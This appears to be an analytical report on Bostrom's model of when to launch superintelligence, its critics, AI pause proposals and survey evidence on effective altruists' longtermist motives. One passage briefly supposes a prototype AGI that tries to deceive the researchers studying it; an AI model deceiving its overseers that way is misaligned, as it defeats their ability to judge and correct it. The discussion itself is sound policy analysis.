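The more useful models let people postpone the launch while researchers make AI safer. Waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime. If the initial risk is *p* and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the delay that gives existing people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months.

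Bostrom then adds three complications. He discounts future years by 3% a year, since many people care less about the distant future. He assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now. He also assumes that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, which makes people less willing to gamble the years they already have. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the resulting delays when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

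| Version of the model | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years are also worth less and less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

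Discounting future years lengthens the wait before launching AI here because it reduces the value of living for centuries but barely reduces the importance of the risk of dying soon. The prospect of a better life after the launch makes people more impatient, but once that life is attractive enough, making it a thousand times better changes little, since people mainly want the best chance of reaching it.

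In the last version, which includes all three complications, people who face an initial extinction risk of 20% or more launch AI when the risk is still between about 18% and 22%. Few longtermists would launch at that risk if another decade of work could make AI much safer.

Bostrom assumes a death rate that makes waiting look more harmful than it is. To get an average of 40 more years of life, he gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year. That implies 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people alive today will die decades from now. In the version of his model that counts only years of life, replacing his 2.5% with the actual 0.75% lengthens the best delay for a 20% risk from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is probably too long, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they get older, but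 the best delay is still years rather than months. Bostrom's preference for short delays therefore depends partly on a simplified death rate, which is not an ethical assumption.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks researchers would learn much faster once they had a real AGI system to study. He therefore separates the time it takes to build such a system from any pause before its full release.

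In his examples, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI becomes possible. The rate then falls to 25% for a year, to 5% or 10% for five years, and finally to 2%. If AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 20%, and researchers reduce it by 5% a year until then, the best pause once AGI is possible is about nine months. If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they do best to reach it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which means releasing AGI 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

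Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means developing advanced AI quickly, then slowing down before full deployment. This counts against pausing now, since an early pause would use up time that might improve safety more later. But the advice depends on safety research speeding up in that final stage. Nobody has measured how fast it would go, and researchers would have to get useful results from a system that might be trying to deceive them.

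Bostrom also considers tests whose results could change when to launch. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a fifth of its tests. A few passes can therefore separate a terrible system from one that may be fine, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

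Whether a long pause makes sense also depends on changes outside the laboratory. Nearly finished AGI might help people make biological weapons or start wars, which would make a long pause more dangerous. Better medicine would make it less dangerous. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years if people became confident that treatments would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, because most people alive today could then expect to live that long.

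### Who gains from an early launch

The best time to launch advanced AI differs among people alive today. A healthy 20-year-old can wait 15 years for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old with cancer would probably die before then. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a better world.

Many philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that giving the old, the sick and the poor this priority favours an earlier launch. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

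If living to about 70 counts as a full life and further years add little, old people would gain less from the launch, and the young would have a stronger claim to protection until they reached 70. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it rests on confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence about whether they would accept a one-in-five chance that their grandchildren die.

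### Growth against existential risk

Besides improving medicine, AI could raise incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers when people should stop using an AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant risk of extinction for as long as they use it.

Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, using it carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in that year. If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the value of a year of life after *T* years is 6 + 0.1*T*. Another year of AI adds 0.1 to that value but brings an expected loss of 1% of it. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the value reaches 10, which happens after 40 years. By then people have accepted about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

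If each doubling of income improves life only half as much as the one before, people should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of around 4%. The result depends far more on how much people value being richer than one would expect from most public arguments about AI.

According to Bostrom, Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. That makes sense because someone who already has plenty of money may still badly want more years of life. So even among people who give no weight to future generations, someone who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods could oppose it at a level of risk that someone hoping for a cure for ageing would accept.

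### Consent and the wish for humanity to survive

The strongest objections to Bostrom's paper concern what he leaves out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström proposes that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He argues that telling them they are confused about their own interests would be an especially dangerous kind of paternalism.

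Jan Kulveit made a related point about the surgery comparison on LessWrong. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, whereas in Bostrom's calculations a social planner seems to choose for everyone. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that analysing a patient's options can inform the choice without taking it away from the patient. He expects the real decision about AI won't come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so he thinks it is useful to know what different people have at stake. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström, who thinks launching without consent would be wrong even if the calculation supported it.

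Another objection is that living people care about more than their own lifespans. They want their children to live, and many want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom accepts that concern for children favours a longer wait, but notes that people also love their parents, who may not have time to wait. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. He admits that the wish for humanity to survive is outside his paper's scope and would need separate analysis.

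One commenter thought that society obviously shouldn't base its decisions on a view with this omission. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one element of a more complicated ethics, and thinks philosophers should work out what each element implies. He had done the same for the impersonal view in his earlier papers, which are even further from how governments make decisions.

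Even a modest concern for future generations would make the optimal delay much longer. One reader altered Bostrom's model so that people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. If the initial risk is 20% and a tenth of the remaining risk is removed each year, the formula then gives a delay of almost eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Someone could want that longer pause while still caring far more about people alive today than about all future generations.

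Häggström also accuses Bostrom of including a "deniability clause" that lets him say he is only exploring one ethical view, while readers come away thinking that humanity should hurry. Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he told Kulveit that the misuse Kulveit feared was plausible. Bostrom's conclusion begins by repeating that he has considered only existing people, but the sentence that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" doesn't include that condition, so readers who see it quoted alone could miss it. Critics make a similar complaint about AI safety organisations, that people hear a conclusion without the ethics behind it, though here the conclusion favours speed.

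### Unequal risks and doubtful cures

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, this makes a 97% chance that everybody dies equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but the reader thought the gamble was even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

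Bostrom answered that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Those are good reasons to distinguish the two deals, but they also show that expected lifespan leaves out much of what people care about. Another commenter asked why everyone in the models lives longer if the launch succeeds, when the cures might reach only some people.

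Several readers doubted that superintelligence was the only way to get those cures. Bostrom tested what would happen if death rates fell before the launch, but he did not estimate how likely that was. One reader found this gap strange in a paper with such detailed assumptions about safety research. Others suggested cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

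Bostrom agreed that progress in ageing research or cryonics would justify a longer wait for AI. He noted that ageing research has moved slowly so far and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. But AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early. If such AI could do most of the medical work, people alive today would lose much less from a ban that covered only superintelligence.

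### How a pause could backfire

Nobody can simply choose a launch date, so how a pause comes about also matters. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could go wrong. Governments might pause civilian work but exempt the military. Research might move to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to try again when another pause would help more. A temporary measure could also become permanent, particularly if the people in charge always expect to live long enough to wait another few years.

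These dangers depend on who pauses. If the leading company uses its lead for extra safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. This requires no new authority, but Bostrom thinks the leader would be only a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy and secret military work. An international ban could stop companies from moving elsewhere, but it would need strict enforcement and would be the hardest to lift. Bostrom also suggests a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspect each other's data centres.

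People on both sides of the ethical argument should care about most of this. A longtermist may worry even more than others about a pause that becomes permanent, since it could prevent the long and prosperous future she wants to protect.

### What the calls to pause ask for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large technological risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter warned about propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. Someone could worry about all of these without being concerned about the distant future.

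A six-month pause is also fairly easy to justify for people alive today. Even if AI would end all deaths, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom's objection would be about timing, since researchers in 2023 had no AGI to test.

The campaign group PauseAI wants an international treaty that would stop the training of the most powerful systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement similarly calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, and strong public support for building it. The statement mentions human extinction alongside losses of freedom, dignity and control. Its condition about public support comes close to Häggström's demand for consent, and someone could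 insist on it whatever the chance of extinction.

These conditions leave the length of the wait open. If scientists solved the problem in three years, both proposals would amount to a short delay. If they needed 50 years, probably more than half of the people alive today would die before the wait ended. Two people could sign the same statement while expecting very different delays, so it is hard to tell from a signature how either weighs living people against future ones.

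Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much more. According to Bostrom, they want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically enhanced geniuses could help humanity build it safely. That could take generations, and it seems only a longtermist would accept such a delay.

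But they are almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, which is enough to explain the proposal even if they cared only about people alive today. Someone who agrees, and expects safety research to make little progress, has no reason to count the lives AI might save, because they expect it to save none. In Bostrom's own simplest timing model, never launching is the best choice if the risk is 99% and safety makes no progress. Yudkowsky may also care about the far future, as his earlier writing suggests, but his support for a ban is poor evidence that he does.

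MacAskill, a longtermist, criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that the option to slow AI down in future would be "extremely valuable". That is closer to Bostrom's advice to be ready for a late pause than to an immediate ban of unlimited length. Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest critics, supports a moratorium that might be permanent. If support for long pauses came mainly from longtermist values, we would expect MacAskill to favour a longer pause than Torres.

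Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is another example of how hard it is to infer someone's priorities from their general attitude to the speed of AI development. Häggström attacked his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published earlier in 2026, for describing a long list of dangers while insisting on pushing ahead. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A company could support a slower pace because it fears for people alive today, cares about future generations, or doesn't want to slow down alone.

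Support for delay would indicate longtermist values only in a fairly unusual case. Suppose a funder puts the risk of extinction at 5%, expects AI to end most disease and ageing soon after it arrives, and still supports a 30-year ban. Even if the ban removed the risk entirely, it would save 410 million living people in expectation, while well over a billion would die of disease and ageing that AI would have prevented. That funder must care about something besides the number of living people saved, and the obvious candidate is future generations. But the funder might instead think it wrong to gamble with people's lives without their consent.

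## What effective altruists and AI safety researchers say they believe

Surveys are more direct evidence of whose lives people have in mind than their views on delaying AI are. Most of the evidence comes from the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. Between 2022 and 2024, agreement with longtermism among effective altruists fell very slightly, while the priority they gave AI risk rose. This suggests that their priorities changed because of something about AI, not because they came to see future generations differently. But many effective altruists don't work on AI safety, and the survey hasn't included a question about whether those who do would still do so for the sake of people alive today.

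### Agreement with longtermism, 2019 to 2024

| Survey | Question about longtermism | Answer | Average rating of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Pick one of five broad causes | 40.8% picked the long-term future | Third, behind global poverty and research on choosing causes |
| 2020 | Agree or disagree with a statement of longtermism | 68.5% agreed, 17.7% disagreed | Behind global poverty, level with research on choosing causes |
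| 2022 | Agree or disagree that the far future matters most | 46% agreed, 37% disagreed | Roughly level with global poverty and biosecurity at the top |
| 2024 | Same as 2022 | Average agreement about 0.1 points lower, on a five-point scale | Level with global health and poverty at the top |

The first figure comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* and the third from Elsey and Moss's (2024) report on the 2022 survey, in *EA Survey*.

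The 68.5% and 46% figures aren't comparable, so the drop between them doesn't establish that support for longtermism collapsed. David Moss, who helps run the survey, gave the 2020 figure in reply to a reader and didn't quote the statement behind it. The later figure measures agreement with a statement Rethink Priorities introduced in 2022, which says that the effects of our actions on the very distant future are "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good". This is close to strong longtermism, and someone who accepts MacAskill's weaker definition could easily disagree with it.

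Only 2022 and 2024 can therefore be compared fairly, and the change between them was tiny. Average agreement would fall by 0.1 points if one person in ten moved one step, for example from "somewhat agree" to "neither agree nor disagree". In both years, the answers formed two groups, one leaning towards longtermism and one leaning against it, with fewer people in between.

Ratings of AI risk rose over the same two years. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that around 70% of respondents in 2024 called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. 35% chose "top priority" for AI risk, and 30% chose it for global health.

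Ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security, which longtermists also favour, fell between 2022 and 2024. Only AI risk and animal welfare gained. A change specific to AI, such as faster progress or forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner, explains this pattern better than a general increase in concern about humanity's long-term survival. If effective altruists had become more concerned about survival in general, their ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security should have risen too.

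Some of the longer rise could come from a change in who answered. People who describe themselves as highly engaged in effective altruism rate AI risk higher than others do, and their share of respondents grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. But Elsey and Moss found that ratings of AI risk rose among less engaged people too. In 2024, highly engaged people gave longtermist causes 38.9% of an imaginary budget, less engaged people gave them 29.7%, and the overall average was 35.0%. Those figures imply that about 58% of respondents were highly engaged, close to the 2022 share, so a change in engagement is unlikely to explain the latest increase.

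### What counts as a longtermist cause

In another result from 2022, Elsey and Moss found that 37.6% of respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 21% only to a "neartermist" one. Another 26% gave it to at least one of each, and the remaining 16% to neither. Among highly engaged respondents, the gap was much wider, at 47% longtermist only to 13% neartermist only. Less engaged respondents leaned slightly the other way, at 26% to 31%.

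Elsey and Moss counted AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear risk, other existential risks and a general category for longtermist work as longtermist causes, whatever a person's reason for choosing them. These figures therefore don't show that most committed effective altruists put future generations first. Someone who rated AI above everything else only because she thought it would kill her in 2035 would count among the 37.6%.

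The comparison was also slightly uneven. A person could qualify through any of five longtermist causes but only three neartermist ones (global poverty, mental health and a general category). Animal welfare and climate change counted as neither, although farmed animals are alive today.

A commenter, JWS, objected that longtermism is a reason for choosing a cause, not a set of causes. He noted that people with person-affecting views can worry about nuclear war, and that many people working on AI risk expect the danger soon. He feared that the labels would entrench a division that didn't match what people believed. Moss agreed that people support these causes for various reasons, as the report notes in a footnote, but he defended the labels as established usage. He also thought that differences in how people handle evidence explained the split better than their attitudes to the near or distant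 future.

The 2019 and 2024 surveys have a similar problem, because each put the long-term future and catastrophic risk in a single category. In 2019 the category was called "Long Term Future/Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction". Rethink Priorities found that 85% of people who had rated AI risk a top priority picked it, but the only alternatives were global poverty, animal welfare, work to support the movement itself, and "other". In 2024 the budget category was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". When a reader asked why AI should count as longtermist if it might kill people within ten years, Moss replied that people who rated AI higher gave this category almost twice as much. Given its name, they would probably have done so whichever generation they had in mind.

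Rethink Priorities used plainer labels in a smaller survey of about 600 people, which ran from December 2023 to January 2024. On average, respondents gave 23.2% of resources to AI risk and 16.0% to other existential risks. The total, 39.2%, is slightly more than the 35.0% given to the "longtermist" category in a survey a year later. The two surveys asked different people differently worded questions, so the gap is too small to show that the word "longtermist" put anyone off.

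### Whether longtermists are the ones who prioritise AI

The surveys can still show whether people who believe in longtermism also tend to be concerned about AI. In 2022, agreement with the statement about the far future correlated at 0.457 with a preference for longtermist causes over neartermist ones. That is fairly strong for a single survey question, but it leaves about four-fifths of the variation in people's preferences unexplained. Moss added that comfort with supporting "low-probability, high-impact interventions" predicted these preferences about equally well. Some people may favour work on AI because they are willing to support efforts that are unlikely to succeed but could have a large impact, whether the benefits go to people alive today or to future generations.

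Elsey and Moss also found that people who agreed with longtermism tended to rate AI risk higher, but rated biosecurity and nuclear security only slightly higher, if at all. The pattern was much the same in 2024. The convergence argument predicts the results for pandemics and nuclear war, where longtermists and everyone else in the movement seem to want roughly the same thing. The AI result fits the argument less well. If concern for living people were enough of a reason to make AI a top priority, we might expect people who reject longtermism to rate it about as highly as people who accept it, but they tend to rate it lower.

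This is some of the best evidence that longtermism still contributed to support for AI safety in late 2024, at least among effective altruists. It isn't decisive, because the same books, friends and conferences may have persuaded people of both longtermism and the importance of AI safety. People who doubt longtermism may also think AI is less dangerous, and so rate AI safety lower for reasons unrelated to ethics. Comparing people who give the same probability of AI catastrophe but disagree about how much the far future matters would help separate these explanations.

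### The dispute between AE Studio and Rethink Priorities

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does AI alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. Roughly 30% agreed that they had a positive view of the movement's shift towards longtermist causes, and 35% disagreed. About 25% thought those causes should be the movement's "primary focus", while about 45% disagreed.

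AE Studio also asked how promising various causes were. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk, though most still considered AI risk somewhat promising. They had expected the opposite result, and they overestimated how favorably others would view longtermism. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists had "lukewarm" views of longtermism.

Moss disagreed, and made several objections:

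- In his larger survey, AI risk and biosecurity came out on top among more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations, and also among about 800 people working directly on the movement's causes. A lack of committed members in his sample couldn't explain the difference.
- "Promising" is ambiguous. People may use it for a young cause with room to grow, and they can call every cause promising, whereas his survey asked how much of the movement's resources each cause should get.
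- A longtermist might reject a "primary focus" on longtermist causes because she wants effective altruism to stay open to all causes. She might also think the movement had handled the shift badly.
- The average hides a division. His respondents included many people who favoured longtermism and many who opposed it, which is different from a movement full of people who feel lukewarm.

AE Studio replied that the answers it received hadn't split into two groups and that different questions get different results. It also pointed out that Moss's own research had found that complaints about the movement's priorities, including too much emphasis on AI, were among the most common reasons for dissatisfaction. It did drop "lukewarm" from its headline, which now says that effective altruists "are not collectively aligned about longtermism".

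Moss has the better case about what effective altruists prioritise. His samples are much larger, and asking about resources makes people consider trade-offs. AE Studio also designed its survey for people not doing technical alignment work, because alignment researchers had a separate survey. Leaving those researchers out would tend to lower the ratings for AI. The answers to AE Studio's two questions about longtermism are still evidence that many active members were unhappy with the movement's direction, which Moss doesn't dispute. That unhappiness may help explain why organisations thought it wise to use a word other than "longtermism".

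### AI safety researchers

AE Studio's other survey covered about 125 alignment researchers, including staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its respondents are closer to the group this report is about, but AE Studio asked them mostly about research: which technical approaches looked promising, whether the field was on track, when AGI might arrive, and whether safety work conflicts with making AI more capable. It also measured personality and moral attitudes. Effective altruists scored higher than alignment researchers on compassion, but the scores don't distinguish compassion for people alive today from compassion for their distant descendants.

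About two-thirds of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. One reader objected that the question combined two policies, and AE Studio accepted that it couldn't tell supporters of a full pause from supporters of a slowdown. Another reader used AE Studio's public data to compare researchers by experience, and found that around 55% of those who had published a paper supported the statement, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. The result therefore depends a good deal on who counts as an AI safety researcher.

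No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI safety workers about their motives. This is a serious gap, because in those years the field was hiring many people who may never have been effective altruists. The EA Survey can't fill it. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no 2025 survey.

### Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism

A quick, anonymous survey at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and its forum, is the closest anyone has come to separating concern about extinction from concern about the far future. In April 2023, 31 of about 40 staff answered it at a retreat. Lizka (2023) published the results in *What do staff at CEA believe?* because outsiders sometimes had the wrong idea about the organisation's views. She warned that she had written the questions in a hurry and regretted some of them.

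Staff could tick several statements. Twenty-seven agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a key priority, and 17 agreed that improving how the long-run future goes should be one. Sixteen people ticked both statements, and 11 ticked the one about extinction but not the one about the long-run future.

Some of these 11 people may fear extinction for the sake of the living, but others could be longtermists who think that preventing extinction is the only practical way to help future generations. Thirteen people agreed with another statement in the survey, that future generations matter morally but are hard to affect. Someone who believes this would probably reject the EA Survey's statement that our effects on the far future matter most, even if she cares about a person born in the year 3000 as much as her neighbour. A fall in agreement with the EA Survey's statement could therefore mean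 that people have become less confident about influencing the future, not that they care less about it.

Twenty-three staff thought that reducing existential risk should be a top priority for the movement or their organisation, and 13 called AI the biggest issue facing humanity. Nine, nearly a third of respondents, said they were mostly deferring to other people about AI's importance. This differs from critics' usual picture of staff who share one philosophy and present it strategically. Explaining these nine people's views would require knowing why the people they trusted thought AI was important.

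Staff answered anonymously, so they had less reason to hide an unpopular opinion, though they may still have felt some pressure to do so. Seven respondents leaned towards thinking some colleagues would stigmatise them for their views on causes. Most also felt some pressure to seem better informed about the movement's ideas than they were.

### What leaders have said when asked

Leaders' beliefs matter more to the charge of concealment than ordinary members' beliefs, but there is much less evidence of what leaders believe. *Update on cause area focus working group* reports a poll in which eight respondents were divided over whether 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk. Those in favour must have thought that readers could miss this focus, but they could have wanted a clearer description without suspecting anyone of hiding something.

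Two years of larger surveys of leaders might show whether they privately care more about the far future than they say. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered 25 people at a gathering of the movement's leading organisations. Its subjects included funding needs, valuable skills and hiring, but the answers can't show whom anyone hopes to help. Earlier surveys of leaders covered causes, but critics complained that the organisers had invited mostly longtermists. A commenter on the 2022 results recalled that people who promoted global health had historically not been invited, which would make longtermism among leaders partly a result of the guest list.

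### People the surveys miss

All of these surveys rely on volunteers. Rethink Priorities recruits through open invitations, such as *Please take the EA Survey 2024* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Demographics*, the organisation checks whether answers vary with the link people followed or how willing they were to respond. These checks help show how much the sample might mislead, but they can't cover people who never respond.

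People who volunteer for a survey can differ from the rest of the field. AE Studio, for example, donated $40 to charity for each eligible respondent to its survey. One person admitted taking part after seeing the survey promoted in a discussion group for AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money and could receive the donation. He doubted whether he had done enough research to count as an alignment researcher.

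People who have left the movement are harder to account for. In 2019, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason effective altruists gave for losing interest. If people who care mainly about global poverty leave because they dislike the emphasis on AI, the remaining members will look more longtermist even if none of them has changed their mind. Departures can also make the membership look less longtermist, because someone who used to call herself an effective altruist and now says only that she works on AI safety may stop taking the EA Survey. The number of respondents fell from roughly 3,000 in 2022 to 1,850 in 2024, so either kind of departure could hide a small change in beliefs or be mistaken for one.

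Of the 1,944 people who said in the 2019 survey whether they had changed their minds, 42% favoured a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Rethink Priorities found that, of those who switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty and slightly more than half now chose the long-term option when forced to pick one. Respondents reported their past views from memory, and the survey recorded which causes they switched between but not why. Still, the results show that a lot of movement towards longtermist causes happened before 2020.

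The largest omission is the people who decide where the money goes. Even if Tuna and Moskovitz filled in the EA Survey, they would be two anonymous respondents among nearly two thousand. Their money may also influence what everyone else believes. A commenter on the 2022 results cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy provided 72% of the funding for building the effective altruism movement, mostly for longtermist work, and was not surprised that a cause with so much support had many adherents. Moss agreed that funding has some influence but doubted that it explains most of the pattern, because respected people in the movement can persuade others without paying them.

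### What the answers mean for the charge

If leaders were hiding their real motives, they should rank the far future higher in anonymous surveys than in public, but no published survey makes that comparison. The CEA results only weakly support the claim that they are hiding them, since just over half of the staff made the long-run future a key priority when they could answer anonymously, and their employer let the results be published. Longtermism is hardly a secret among ordinary members, since nearly half of the respondents in 2022 accepted a strong version of it and the results are public. A donor who sees only a fund's description might not know this, but the surveys don't measure what donors know.

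Surveys cannot test the charge that priorities stayed the same, because the charge implies nothing about what people believe. They do show that members gave AI risk a higher priority after the renamings than before, so emphasis within the movement changed, regardless of what the funders did.

Rethink Priorities and CEA didn't ask people to rate algorithmic discrimination or surveillance, two harms that AI already causes, so the results don't show how effective altruists would have rated them. In 2020 Rethink Priorities let people suggest other causes. Protecting democracy and preventing authoritarianism were among the most common suggestions, and some people also suggested reducing inequality. Loi and colleagues might welcome those answers, though it is unclear how many respondents had AI in mind.

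The surveys are evidence against a large change of values among effective altruists between 2022 and 2024. They fit fairly well with changed expectations about when advanced AI will arrive. They also fit with organisations repackaging their message, because leaders could have chosen new words while members' beliefs stayed much the same.

### The question nobody has asked

A better survey would ask AI safety workers and funders whether they would still put AI safety first if only people alive today counted, a question that seems to be missing from all of these surveys. Zabel and Nanda have both publicly said, in effect, that they would. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues would agree, or whether those colleagues would have given the same answer in 2020.

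The answers would be much more useful if each person also estimated when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to kill everyone, because people can change their answers when their forecasts change, even if their values stay the same. Researchers would also have to survey the same people again a few years later, and report the answers of funders and senior staff separately without identifying them. There are so few large funders that keeping them anonymous might be impossible.

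People may also give the answer that makes them look best, so the survey should make them choose between the two concerns, as in the choice between saving more living people (Project A) and doing more to prevent extinction (Project B). If most grantmakers chose Project B because of people who might live thousands of years from now, while their organisations told donors only about dangers to people alive today, critics would finally have good evidence that the reason given to donors wasn't the main one.
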